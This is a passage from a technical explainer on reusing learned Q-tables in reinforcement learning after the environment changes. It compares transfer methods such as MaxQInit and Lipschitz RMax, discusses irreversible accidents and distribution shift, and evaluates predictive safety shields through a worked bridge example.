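Another kind of guarantee limits the number of mistakes an agent makes. In *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Brunskill and Li (2013) define a mistake as a step at which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the optimal one. An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes") if, with high probability, the number of mistakes it makes is at most polynomial in the size of the task and the required precision.

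R-Max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, is one such algorithm. It builds a model of the environment, but until the agent has tried a state-action pair a set number of times, it treats the pair as unknown and gives it the highest value any task could offer, which is 1/(1 − γ) if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Delayed Q-learning, published by Strehl and colleagues in 2006, needs no model. It also starts from high values, but waits for several experiences of a pair before changing that pair's Q-table entry.

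The proofs assume that every entry is optimistic, meaning at least as high as the true optimal value. The highest entry in a state is then at least as high as the return from the best action. If the agent takes the action with that entry and receives about that much, it is acting almost optimally. If it receives less, it can correct an entry that was too high, and it can make only a limited number of such corrections. The argument fails if the best action's entry is too low, because the agent may never try that action.

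Optimism doesn't require the highest possible values. Abel, Jinnai and colleagues (2018), in *Policy and Value Transfer in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, set out how the two algorithms benefit from lower starting values U(s, a), provided that these never fall below Q*(s, a). For R-Max, the limit on mistakes is proportional to the number of pairs for which

U(s, a) ≥ V*(s) − ε

For Delayed Q-learning, it is proportional to the total amount by which entries exceed V*(s).

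In the bridge example's training environment, rewards lie between 0 and 10, so no value can exceed 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If all five entries start at 100, their total excess over Q* is 453, compared with zero if they start at Q*. R-Max gains less, because its count of state-action pairs only falls from five to four. That count can't go below the number of states, since every state has a best action whose entry must be at least V*(s).

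A single old Q* offers these savings only if no optimal value is higher in the new task. The repaired bridge, a new ferry and a larger reward all break this condition. Lecarpentier and colleagues give another example, a T-shaped maze in which the agent walks down a corridor to a fork. The reward was up in the old task and is down in the new one. A method that matches states by how similar their immediate transitions and rewards are pairs the two forks, so the agent inherits a preference for going up.

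If the old value of going down was 0, a greedy agent never switches to going down, because each unrewarded trip lowers the value of going up toward 0 but never below it. As in the shortcut maze, random exploration may take a very long time to find the new reward. The copied table causes no accident here, but the agent receives no reward during that time.

### The maximum over past tasks

An agent that has solved several related tasks can do better than copying one table. Abel and colleagues assume that somebody draws each task at random from a fixed collection, and that the agent doesn't know which task it has received. Their method, MaxQInit, starts each entry at the highest value that any past task gave to that action:

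U(s, a) = max Q_M(s, a), over all past tasks M

If the past tasks include every task in the collection, this table has the lowest values that are still optimistic for all of them. Optimism keeps the agent from missing a good action, but it doesn't keep the agent from trying a dangerous one. Suppose the bridge is sound in some tasks and collapsed in others. The old tables give Short a value of 9 where the bridge is sound and −90 where it has collapsed, and they give Long 8.1 in both cases. The new agent starts with the higher value for each action, 9 for Short and 8.1 for Long, so it tries the bridge first and falls if the bridge has collapsed.

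Early on, the agent may not yet have met the task with the highest values. MaxQInit therefore starts the first tasks from the highest conceivable value and switches to the maximum later. If the rarest task has probability p_min, the chance of missing it in t draws is at most (1 − p_min)ᵗ. To bring this down to δ, the agent needs

t ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

tasks. At a 5% risk, that is 29 tasks if p_min is 0.1 and 299 if it is 0.01.

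These numbers apply to only one rare task. Abel and colleagues fix a state-action pair and bound the chance of missing the one task with the highest value there. They then conclude that the agent will have seen every task, which does not follow, because different pairs may have their highest values in different tasks. The chance of missing at least one task is about 41% with ten equally likely tasks and 29 draws, and over 99% with a hundred equally likely tasks and 299 draws.

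Brunskill and Li give ln(C/δ)/p_min as the number of draws that is enough to cover all C tasks in the collection, where δ is the risk of missing a task and p_min is the probability of drawing the least likely one. At a 5% risk, this is 53 draws for ten equally likely tasks and 761 for a hundred.

| Equally likely tasks | Draws needed to meet one given task | Draws sufficient to meet all |
|---|---|---|
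| 10 | 29 | 53 |
| 100 | 299 | 761 |

The smaller count is enough if one task has the highest value for every action. A missed task also does no harm if another task has values at least as high. The proof also has a smaller gap. It allows each learned value to be wrong by up to ε but doesn't add ε to the maximum, so an entry could end up slightly too low.

Neither count helps if the new task comes from outside the collection. If the bridge was broken in every past task and somebody then repairs it, the maximum for Short is still −90, however many tasks the agent has solved. The formula also works only if p_min is positive. If the bridge's failure rate could be any number between 0 and 1, there would be infinitely many possible tasks, and no finite number of draws would cover them all.

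Abel and colleagues tested MaxQInit on 11 × 11 grids. The agent started in the bottom left corner and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, whose location was chosen at random from seven cells for each task. Those cells were all near the upper right corner in one version and near the three corners away from the start in the other. The agent had 100 episodes of 100 steps in each task, and the results were averaged over 100 tasks. With ordinary Q-learning, MaxQInit beat a table filled with the highest conceivable value. With R-Max and Delayed Q-learning, it did at least as well and often better.

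It also beat a table based on the average task, even though the optimal policy for the average task is the best one for an agent that can't learn when only the rewards differ between tasks. So the best values for an agent that can't learn can be a poor start for one that can. In a related test, each task placed the goal at the end of one of twelve hallways leading away from the center of a grid. An agent following the average-task policy always walked down the same hallway, so it found the goal in about one task in twelve. After 60 steps, agents that moved at random had collected more reward.

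Another experiment varied the number of past tasks. The goal could be in any of 21 cells near a corner, and Delayed Q-learning agents switched to initializing with the maximum after 20, 40 or 60 tasks. Even 20 tasks sped up learning, although on average about eight of the 21 goals would not yet have appeared. It probably helped that the goals were close together, because a table learned for one goal also has high values near its neighbors. Missing a task could matter much more if it were isolated and very different from the others.

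### An old Q* plus a distance

Lipschitz RMax, the algorithm of Lecarpentier and colleagues, can make a single old task useful. It relies on the distance described earlier, which limits how much Q*(s, a) can differ between two environments. Adding the distance to the old value gives a number that the new value cannot exceed:

U(s, a) = Q*_old(s, a) + d(s, a)

With several old tasks, the agent calculates this limit for each and uses the smallest. Every limit is valid for the new task, so the smallest is the most informative. MaxQInit has to take a maximum across the old tasks because the new task could be any of them. The agent also caps the limit at R-Max's usual 1/(1 − γ).

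The agent doesn't know the distances when it arrives, so the algorithm proceeds in steps:

1. It assumes the largest possible difference for every pair it has not yet explored.
2. It chooses the action with the highest upper limit and records the results.
3. Once it has tried a pair often enough, it compares its new model of that pair with the models saved from old tasks.
4. It recalculates the distances and the upper limits, and continues.

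Because the limits never exceed those of R-Max, the bound on mistakes is no worse than for learning from scratch. This is what Lecarpentier and colleagues mean when they say the method avoids negative transfer with high probability. The guarantee requires extra computing time, because with N old tasks the agent solves 2N + 1 systems of equations each time a state-action pair becomes known.

The distance doesn't show whether a change was for the better or worse, so the agent must allow for an improvement in either case. If the bridge fails one time in five, the distance for Short is 19.8. An agent that knew this distance would start with 9 + 19.8 = 28.8 for Short, although the true value is −10.8. This makes the bridge more attractive than the copied value of 9 did. An agent that required ten trials of Cross before trusting its model would fall about twice on average. The next section discusses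 this conflict between optimism and caution.

Without prior knowledge, the limits may not help at first. For rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible model difference at one state-action pair is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 at γ = 0.9, while no value can exceed 10. Lecarpentier and colleagues let the engineer supply a smaller limit on this difference, D_max. If D_max is 0.1, the full distance is at most about 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so any old value below 9 immediately gives a useful limit.

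The agent can also estimate D_max from past tasks, but it must have met the two tasks that differ most. If each of these has at least a 0.1 probability of being drawn, the agent needs 35 tasks to keep the risk of missing either one to 5%. This count, too, covers only one state-action pair.

Lecarpentier and colleagues' main experiment compared the methods on an 11 × 11 grid. The agent started in the center, and three cells in the upper right corner gave rewards between 0.8 and 1. Tasks differed in these rewards and in the chance, from 0 to 0.1, that the agent slipped and made a different move. MaxQInit needs a finite collection of tasks, so they used five and drew from them 15 times. The agent had 2,000 episodes of 10 steps on each draw, and they repeated the whole experiment ten times.

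Lipschitz RMax never did worse than R-Max and improved on it from the second task onwards, while MaxQInit didn't help until the twelfth. Once it did, its limits were tight enough that the agent hardly had to explore. A combination that used the lower of the two methods' limits did best. Smaller values of D_max made learning faster.

Its agents did not improve steadily within a task, however. They earned high rewards in the first episodes by going to places that had been good before. As the limits for those places came down, unexplored places began to look better, and rewards fell while the agents tried them. They settled on the best policy only after this exploration.

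In a corridor where the agent could go left or right and the goal was always at the right end, Lipschitz RMax again began to benefit at the second of 20 tasks and MaxQInit at the twelfth. In a maze with two equally likely arrangements of walls, the version that estimated D_max from experience did best over 30 tasks. Lecarpentier and colleagues ran each of these smaller tests only once.

None of the experiments met the conditions of the proof. The agents treated a state-action pair as known after 10 trials, but the proof requires about 100,000 to reach the stated accuracy. A whole task in the main experiment lasted only 20,000 steps, so the agents could not have tried any pair that often. Lecarpentier and colleagues checked and found that 10 trials did not give the required accuracy. The algorithms still performed well, which is evidence that the method works in these grids, but the guarantee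 does not explain their performance.

### What each method must know in advance

The oldest of these multi-task methods, by Brunskill and Li, requires the most. The agent solves the first tasks from scratch and then groups them into a small number of models. In each later task, it eliminates models that don't fit its experience until one remains, then uses everything it has learned about that one. Five years before MaxQInit, Brunskill and Li also suggested taking the maximum over the upper limits of the remaining models. Their maximum falls as the agent rules models out, whereas MaxQInit's starting table is fixed for each task.

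The guarantee requires an upper limit on the number of different tasks and a minimum amount by which any two of them differ. The agent must also be able to travel from any state to any other within a known average time, which rules out irreversible accidents such as falling into a river and never getting out.

| Method | What the engineer must supply | What undermines the benefit or guarantee |
|---|---|---|
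| Tkachuk and colleagues | A table that is exact except for one identified entry | An error in any other entry |
| Golowich and Moitra | A table and an acceptable worst-case regret | A best action whose entry is too low |
| Cheung and Lyu; Wu and colleagues | Old data and a limit on the change for each action or state-action pair | A change larger than the limit |
| Brunskill and Li | Limits on the number of tasks, their differences and the travel time between states | A new kind of task, or a state with no way back |
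| MaxQInit | The probability of the rarest task | A task the agent has not met, with higher values |
| Lipschitz RMax | Models of old tasks, and preferably D_max | Inaccurate models, or a D_max that is too small |

Some of this information is easier to get than the rest. Lecarpentier and colleagues argue that people often have a rough idea of D_max. For example, someone who moves from one Atari game to another does not expect objects to jump across the screen at random. Cheung and Lyu mention work that estimated limits on change by cross-validation, which tests predictions from one part of the data on another. Such estimates still assume that future changes will resemble past ones.

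A Q-table alone contains none of these quantities, so an engineer who wants a stronger guarantee than Watkins and Dayan's eventual convergence should also save the data, visit counts and environment model from training. With only the table, the engineer can use Golowich and Moitra's method, but must accept a higher worst-case regret in return for a possible saving. A later section describes DQInit, which also uses values from past tasks and is designed for agents with neural networks.

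## When do inherited values lead to unsafe actions?

The guarantees in the previous section limit regret or the number of mistakes, and neither measures harm. If the bridge always fails, a greedy agent with the inherited table falls twice before it switches, for a regret of 196.2. An agent that needlessly took the detour 218 times in the training environment, at a regret of 0.9 per trip, would have the same total without ever falling.

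### Regret assumes that the agent survives

Regret is a total, so an accident affects the average less and less as the agent goes on to do well. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) objects that no amount of excellent driving can make up for an earlier car crash. It points out that nearly all learning theory assumes the agent can recover from any error. This assumption allows an algorithm to try every action and still have a low average loss.

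Suppose instead that the first fall destroys the agent. It loses 98.1 in that episode and 8.1 in every later one, because it never collects the reward for the detour again. Its regret over 1,000 episodes is about 8,190, and the average regret per episode approaches 8.1 instead of zero.

No algorithm can rule out unsafe actions without some knowledge of the environment. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't find out which is which without choosing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same point with a pair of environments in which, whatever policy the agent follows, its regret grows in proportion to time in one of them. An inherited Q-table ranks the two actions, but the ranking only helps if the action that leads to low reward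 is the same one as in training.

Some theorists avoid the problem by judging the agent only against what it could still have achieved from the states it reached. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent that enters Hell counts as a success by this standard, because all its later actions are equally good.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a different objective, one that reflects the risk of an accident. It treats the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplies the payoffs instead of adding them. An agent with a 99.9% chance of staying safe in each round has a nearly perfect average, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds is only about 37%.

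*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) shows that an agent can end up performing a task well after doing harm many times while learning it. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to learn to reach a goal on an island without touching the water, which would break it. Both algorithms tested solved the task, but with each one the robot stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. The robot received its distance from the water, but neither algorithm could use this as a safety constraint.

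### Routes to harm

An inherited table can lead to harm in several ways, and not all of them require an error in the table.

When a hazard moves, the agent may be wrong about both its old and new locations. Suppose the bridge always failed in training, so the agent inherits −90 for Short and 8.1 for Long. Someone then repairs the bridge, but a flood washes away the last part of the detour, where the agent now falls and receives −100. Short is now worth 9 and Long is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × (−100) = −81. A greedy agent takes Long and falls. Even if it keeps learning, its value for Long drops towards −81 but never reaches the −90 it inherited for Short, so it falls on every trip and never tries the repaired bridge.

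A hazard may also be missing from the reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her reward function works well when she tests it on grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which she never thought to penalise, and if it maximises her reward function, it drives through the lava. The robot plans its route in the new environment instead of copying a table, so the failure comes from the reward function alone.

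Further learning can't correct such an omission if the reward function stays the same. Suppose every crossing now shakes stones loose from the bridge onto a footpath below. Cross still earns 10, every inherited entry still satisfies the Bellman equation, and the agent has no regret, but people under the bridge get hurt. Leike and colleagues call this a specification problem, meaning that the reward the agent receives differs from the performance its designer cares about.

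Sometimes people accept less risk than before, even though the environment and reward function have not changed. Suppose the bridge failed on 0.5% of crossings even in training, when the robot carried nothing. Short is then the best route, with a value of 8.505. If the robot now carries passengers and its operator allows at most one fall in 1,000 trips, the optimal policy exceeds that limit. The detour would have the higher value in the table only if the designer had set the penalty for a fall above 190 instead of at 100. Jin and colleagues warn that a policy trained without hard safety constraints may violate them in deployment. They also let the set of permitted states vary over time, so a bridge could be off limits only while people are underneath.

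Finally, inherited values can lead to unsafe actions in states that the agent hardly visited in training. Suppose a fall now drops the agent into a river, where it can Climb out for a reward of −1 or Drift over a weir for a reward of −100. In training it was in the river once and tried Climb. With α = 0.5 and a starting table of zeros, the entry for Climb is −0.5 and the entry for Drift is still 0, so a greedy agent drifts over the weir.

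*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the general form of this problem support mismatch, where the learned policy chooses actions that the training data may not contain. It lists two further problems for agents that keep learning after deployment: the environment drifts, and the agent must respect its constraints even while it explores. These two problems can easily occur together, because a change in the environment takes the agent to unfamiliar states, and exploring those states exposes it to the hazard.

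### What an entry leaves out

An engineer who inspects the Q-table before deployment won't find a warning of any of this, partly because each entry is a single expected value. The three bridges below would all have the same entry for Cross:

| Reward for a successful crossing | Chance of a fall | Reward for a fall | Entry for Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 | 0 | – | 7.8 |
| 10 | 2% | −100 | 7.8 |
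| 10 | 0.2% | −1,090 | 7.8 |

A greedy agent has no reason to prefer one of these bridges to another, although an operator might accept only the one that never fails. Leike and colleagues observe that standard reinforcement learning maximises return without regard to risk, and suggest that agents could account for risk by learning a distribution of returns for each action.

The table also doesn't record how much evidence supports each entry. After ten successful crossings with α = 0.5, the entry for Cross is 9.99, almost the same as it would be after a thousand. But if the bridge failed on 26% of crossings, ten successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty, and Cross would be worth about −18.5. For a thousand successes in a row to be as likely, the failure rate could be only about 0.3%.

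Storing the spread and a visit count would help only with risks that were present in training. If the bridge never failed in a thousand training runs, the recorded spread is zero and the confidence is high, and both are misleading once the bridge has weakened. Engineers therefore also need evidence from outside the table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends reporting how well the training data cover the task, how often the agent chooses actions outside those data, and how it performs after the environment has drifted.

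### The lava world

The best-known demonstration of a moved hazard is the lava world in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments from DeepMind that covers eight safety problems. The agent has to get past a lake of lava to reach a goal, and a narrow bridge of safe cells crosses the lava. The agent always trains on the same layout, but in the test the bridge is randomly placed one cell higher or lower. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

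Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, and A2C, which learns a policy directly. Both algorithms were recent at the time and used small neural networks instead of tables. They trained each for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both learned the training layout, but in the test Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

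These averages don't show how many agents ended up in the lava. An agent that spends all 100 steps bumping into a wall gets −100 without harm, so a low return can mean either an accident or a harmless failure. Discarding runs also makes the results look somewhat better than they would with all 20 seeds.

The agents observed the whole grid, including the lava. But the layout never changed in training, so they could do well by learning a fixed route, without learning that the route depended on where the lava was. Rainbow also estimated a distribution of returns for each action, as Leike and colleagues recommend for managing risk. Standard Rainbow, however, uses only the average of that distribution to choose actions, and a distribution learned on one layout contains no information about another.

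Leike and colleagues propose two kinds of solution. The agent could use feedback from its sensors to detect lava and steer around it, which lets it respond to changes as they happen. Or it could follow the route that stayed farthest from the lava in training, which would protect it from changes it fails to notice between observations. They rule out training on many different layouts for this test, because the shifted bridge would then be a familiar case.

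If the Q-table identifies states only by the agent's position, the agent can't use the sensor-based solution, because it looks up the same entries wherever the lava is. Keeping a distance from the lava would work, but Q* assigns no extra value to it. If training never penalized walking next to the edge, the shortest path, which runs along the edge, has the highest value.

### Changing one part of a task at a time

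The lava world tests a single kind of change. In June 2026, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, compared five. Their agents learned to reach a target in a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles, seeing only the cells around them. After 250 episodes, the experimenters changed one part of the task, and the agents went on learning for another 150. Each of the five changes affected a different part:

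- The agent started on the right side of the grid instead of at the bottom.
- The obstacles, which had stood still, moved one cell at every step.
- The penalty for hitting an obstacle fell from 10 to 1, the reward for the target fell from 10 to 1, and the cost of each step rose from 0.0001 to 0.1.
- The agent's view shifted by one cell in both directions, so that things were no longer where they appeared to be.
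- The program rounded the agent's action scores before choosing among them.

Rounding can erase an action gap. For example, rounding the bridge table to the nearest 5 would give both Short and Long a value of 10.

Wibowo and colleagues tested A2C and two other neural-network algorithms: DQN, which applies Q-learning, and PPO, which adjusts its policy in small steps. Just before the change, DQN reached the target in 96% of episodes, A2C in 81% and PPO in 73%. The table gives the lowest success rate after the change and the rate at the end, averaged over five runs. Each rate is a moving average over the latest 50 episodes.

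| What changed | DQN: lowest, end | A2C: lowest, end | PPO: lowest, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start positions | 29%, 48% | 58%, 81% | 33%, 62% |
| Obstacle movement | 66%, 91% | 41%, 44% | 29%, 40% |
| Rewards | 46%, 68% | 53%, 61% | 50%, 62% |
| Agent's view | 17%, 61% | 33%, 65% | 54%, 90% |
| Rounding of scores | 72%, 77% | 76%, 78% | 75%, 83% |

The shifted view caused the deepest drop for DQN and A2C. Moving obstacles did the most lasting damage to A2C and PPO, which had barely recovered by the end, while DQN almost returned to its old level. PPO had a higher success rate after the view shifted (90%) than before, because it was still improving when the change came. Every algorithm had a higher average success rate with no change than under any of the five changes. The runs varied widely, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

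Of the five changes, moving the start position is the most relevant to an inherited table. It leaves Q* unchanged, so a complete and exact table would have needed no correction. Yet DQN's success rate fell from 96% to 29%, and its final rate of 48% was lower than after any of the other four changes. One would expect this if the agents had learned good values only along their usual routes. The evidence is indirect because the agents used neural networks rather than tables and saw only part of the grid.

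Success rates are also a poor guide to safety. An agent that hits an obstacle in this grid stays where it is, so it can collide many times and still reach the target. The change in rewards reduced the collision penalty from the equivalent of 100,000 steps to the equivalent of ten. An agent that adapted well to the new rewards would have had less reason to avoid obstacles, but the reported measures don't include collisions.

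Wibowo and colleagues also reanalysed published tests of agents that had stopped learning. In one, a simulated running robot controlled by PPO lost 84% of its return when the testers added noise to its observations and 34% when they added noise of the same nominal size to its actions. When the noise was in the training rewards instead, the robot did 18% better than one trained without it. A difference between training and deployment therefore does not always reduce performance.

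### When training elsewhere helps

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found something similar with Q-tables. They compare it to learning tennis indoors, where wind doesn't interfere with practising the basic strokes. They tested 60 variations of simple versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. They made the noisy variations by adding small random amounts to the game's transition probabilities, so that moves occasionally had results that were impossible in the original.

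For each noisy game, one agent trained in the original game and another trained in the noisy game, and then both played the noisy game. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes with Q-learning or Sarsa, and each result was an average over 500 agents. In many of the games, the agent trained in the original game scored higher. This also happened in some tests with more meaningful changes, such as Pac-Man ghosts that could teleport.

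This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem for Q-learning, which guarantees an accurate table only in the long run. After 1,000 episodes in the noisy game, an agent may have only a rough estimate of that game's Q*. An accurate table for a slightly different game can be better than that estimate.

On average, the agent trained in the noisy game did better when the two agents had tried very different state-action pairs. When they had tried mostly the same ones, the agent from the quiet game did as well or better. Bono and colleagues also report correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong between the difference in exploration and the difference in reward. As they define these quantities, however, a positive correlation would imply the opposite pattern, so the group comparison is the clearer evidence.

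The main dangers in these games were already present in training, which matters for safety. Pac-Man met ghosts in the quiet version too, and lost reward when they caught it. By contrast, an agent trained on a bridge that never fails has no experience of falling. The scores are also average rewards, so we can't tell from them whether the agents trained in the quiet games had fewer accidents.

### Is non-negative transfer safe?

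Lecarpentier and colleagues call their transfer method non-negative, and say that this makes it "applicable online and safe". Their guarantee keeps the agent from wasting time on misleading old values, but the agent can still have accidents because it learns about dangerous actions by trying them.

Meeting the guarantee's requirements can even lead to more accidents. If Cross always fails but still has the highest upper limit, an agent that made the roughly 100,000 trials required by the proof could fall that many times before it ruled out the bridge. In Lecarpentier and colleagues' grid, agents that explored an unpromising region merely received no reward, but exploring it would have been dangerous if it had held lava.

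The underlying conflict is between optimism and caution about actions whose value is uncertain. An optimistic agent assumes the best value the evidence allows, and a cautious agent assumes the worst. Suppose both know the detour is worth 8.1 but not whether the bridge is sound or has collapsed, so Short is worth either 9 or −90. The optimistic agent compares 9 with 8.1 and takes the bridge, while the cautious agent compares −90 with 8.1 and takes the detour.

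If the bridge is sound, the cautious agent loses 0.9 on every trip and never learns that the detour is unnecessary. If the bridge has collapsed, the optimistic agent loses 98.1 on the first trip, which equals the loss from 109 unnecessary detours.

Which of them does better depends on whether the agent survives the fall. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the bridge has collapsed, and that a single crossing reveals whether it has. If a sound bridge gains the agent 0.9 per trip, the expected gain from testing it is 0.9 × 0.9 × N = 0.81N over N trips. If the agent survives a fall and returns to the detour, the expected loss is 0.1 × 98.1 = 9.81. The expected gain exceeds this loss once the agent makes at least 13 trips.

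If the fall destroys the agent, it also loses the 8.1 from each of the remaining N − 1 trips. The expected cost becomes

0.1 × (98.1 + 8.1 × (N − 1)) = 9 + 0.81N

which exceeds the gain by 9 for every N. However long the agent expects to operate, testing the bridge is never worth it, although the chance of collapse is the same as before.

### When errors can be undone

A defender of optimism can reply that the surviving agent was right to test the bridge, and that many agents are in its position. Where every error can be undone, trying a bad action costs a limited amount, and the knowledge lasts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states the requirement in general terms: an agent that switches to the optimal policy must be able to recover most of the value at any time, and recovering from mistakes must become less costly as time goes on. Several common assumptions limit the cost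 of an error:

- Something returns the agent to the start after each episode, in working order.
- The agent can get from any state to any other by its own actions. Theorists call such a task communicating.
- The task has only one state and its rewards are bounded, so a bad choice has no effect beyond its own reward.

These conditions hold in a simulator, a board game or a maze without traps, and the case for optimistic starting values is strong there. The MDP in the bridge example meets the first condition, since every episode begins at Start regardless of how the last one ended. A real bridge might not meet it, because resetting the agent's state doesn't undo damage to anything else. That depends on facts outside the MDP, such as whether someone can retrieve the robot and whether it landed on anyone.

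The assumption that rewards are bounded can fail even in tasks with one state. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) drops this assumption for such tasks and treats gains and losses differently, on the grounds that a single action can be catastrophic but rarely brings an arbitrarily large benefit. Its algorithm is therefore cautious, but its average regret still shrinks towards zero for any fixed distribution of situations.

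## How can an agent use inherited values and stay safe?

An agent that might not survive its first fall has to avoid a weak bridge without first learning from a fall. A copied Q-table contains no warning about the bridge, so the engineer has to find one elsewhere, perhaps in a list of possible failures or in records from the place where the agent will work. Every method below depends on such outside knowledge, and each fails differently when that knowledge is wrong.

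### A shield that plans ahead

If an ordinary shield's safety model can't rule out harm from the agent's chosen action, a fallback controller supplies another action, such as stopping. Jin and colleagues argue that the fallback may be a poor choice for the task, and that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can leave the agent stuck at the edge of the safe region.

Their predictive shield looks further ahead. The agent starts deployment with the Q* it learned in training and a model of the training environment. The engineer chooses a horizon N and a number of planning updates K. On every step:

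1. The program follows the greedy policy through the safety model, checking the next state and up to N steps beyond it. If all those states are safe, the agent takes the greedy action.
2. If the check fails, the program copies the Q-table entries for all states within N + 1 steps.
3. It makes K planning updates to the copy. Each update picks a nearby state and an action at random, works out which action the shield would let through, and looks up the result in the environment model.
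4. The agent picks an ε-greedy action from the revised copy, and the shield replaces that action if it is still unsafe.
5. The program adds the real outcome to the environment model. On the next step, it starts again from the original table.

Because the planning updates include the shield, the copy comes to show what the agent can earn with the shield in place.

Suppose the bridge now fails on one crossing in five, and the agent can also go Back from Bridge to Start for no reward. An ordinary shield would replace Cross with Back, which causes the endless loop described earlier.

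With N = 1, the predictive shield detects the problem at Start, because the greedy route is Short and then Cross. In the planning updates, Cross now leads back to Start. With a step size of 1, the entry for Cross in the copy falls from 10 to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the entry for Short then falls to 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Long is still worth 8.1, so the agent takes the detour. With a step size of 0.1, switching to Long takes 15 updates to each of the two entries, so if K were small, the agent could still make a safe but wasted trip to the bridge.

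With N = 0, the check at Start covers only the move to Bridge, which is safe because the agent can still go back. The shield therefore intervenes only at Bridge. When the agent returns to Start, the original table still gives Short a value of 9, so the loop continues.

### Why the original table stays as it is

The program could end this loop by writing the lower values into the original table. Jin and colleagues decided against this because their algorithm would then amount to a single run of Dyna-Q, which adapts poorly when a blocked route reopens. Dyna-Q showed this weakness in the shortcut maze. If a gate closed for a few steps, the low values would remain in the table after it reopened, and the agent would keep taking the detour. Because the original table is unchanged, the agent heads for the gate as soon as the safety check allows it.

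The idea comes from model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. The drawback here is that the agent has to work out the detour again at the start of every episode.

An agent that keeps the table also never corrects safe but suboptimal choices, because it starts planning only after a safety check fails. If a sound bridge now has the toll of 2 described earlier, the detour is the better route. But the bridge still passes every check, so the agent never switches to the detour.

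### Safety and good performance need different things

Jin and colleagues prove that an agent with their shield never violates the safety constraints if it starts in a state the safety controller covers. For each covered state, the controller lists actions that can lead only to covered states, and the agent takes only listed actions. The proof doesn't depend on Q*, so it would hold even if the Q-table contained random numbers.

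The guarantee needs a correct safety model, a fallback controller and a safe starting state. Jin and colleagues assume that someone supplies the controller and leave its design to other work. In the original bridge task, where the agent can't turn back, no controller can guarantee safety from Bridge because the only action there may end in a fall. The shield therefore rules out Short at Start, even with N = 0. An agent that began an episode at Bridge would have no safe action, and the theorem would not apply to it.

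This kind of guarantee does not depend on how likely a fall is. If the bridge failed on 0.5% of crossings, Short would still be the better route, but the shield would force the agent to take the detour, reducing its return by 0.405 per trip.

For good performance, the values matter again. Jin and colleagues argue that the working copy converges to the Q* of the shielded environment if the planning settings are suitable and three conditions hold:

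- The environment model is complete. If the agent never went Back in training, the model has no result for that action, and the planner can't lower the entry for Cross. The agent walks to the bridge once for nothing, records the result and plans correctly the next time.
- The horizon is so long that one more step would add no new states. With a shorter horizon, the values at its edge come from the old table and may be wrong.
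- The deployment environment is static. The planner applies today's safety constraints to future states, so it can't anticipate a gate that will open later.

### What happened in the gridworlds

Jin and colleagues tested the shield in two small grids based on Leike and colleagues' collection, which includes the lava world. The agent could move in four directions or stop, and it observed only its own position. The reward was +50 for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision and −1 for each step. They trained a Dyna-Q agent for up to 2,000 episodes. They set ε high, at 0.5, so that the agent would fill in much of its environment model.

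In one test, new obstacles lay across the path the agent had learned. In the other, a gate that had always been open in training stayed closed until the third step. The table gives the number of steps taken to reach the goal divided by the fewest possible, averaged over six starting cells, and the computing time per step.

| Method | New obstacles: path length | Seconds per step | Closed gate: path length | Seconds per step |
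|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q without a shield | Collides | – | Collides | – |
| Dyna-Q retrained in the new grid | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.354 | 0.729 |
| Shield that only stops the agent | Stuck | – | 1.000 | 0.747 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | Stuck | – | 1.073 | 0.862 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.150 | 1.058 | 0.936 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.764 | 1.050 | 0.965 |

With the new obstacles, looking one step further let the agent find a nearly optimal route instead of getting stuck. In the run that Jin and colleagues show, the agent with N = 0 was still in a loop after 30 steps. A longer horizon shortened the route slightly more but took over 50% more computing time per step.

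In the gate test, the retrained agent learned to go around, which took 13 steps from one starting cell. The predictive shield with N = 1 got the agent there four steps sooner because it went back to the old route when the gate opened. The simple shield did best, but only because waiting was the right plan in this test. Jin and colleagues point out that if the gate stayed closed until step 7 or later, the agent should go around, but the simple shield would keep it waiting.

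They keep ε above zero so that random choices can free an agent from a loop, and these choices account for some of the extra steps. This fails, for example, on the bridge with N = 0, where the agent chooses randomly only after a failed check. Checks fail only at Bridge, where the shield turns every choice into Back.

These tests show little about how the shield performs when its safety model is wrong. The shield prevented every collision, but only because its model already included the new obstacles. The grids were also tiny and had at most one moving part. Jin and colleagues warn that an obstacle free to move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells by the third step, more than half of either grid. A shield that had to avoid all of them would leave the agent little room to move.

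### When the safety model is wrong

The bridge example shows how much depends on the safety model. In the table below, the bridge fails on one crossing in five, and the agent can go Back and makes no random choices.

| Shield | Safety model | What the agent does | Chance of a fall per episode | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Crosses the bridge | 20% | −10.8 |
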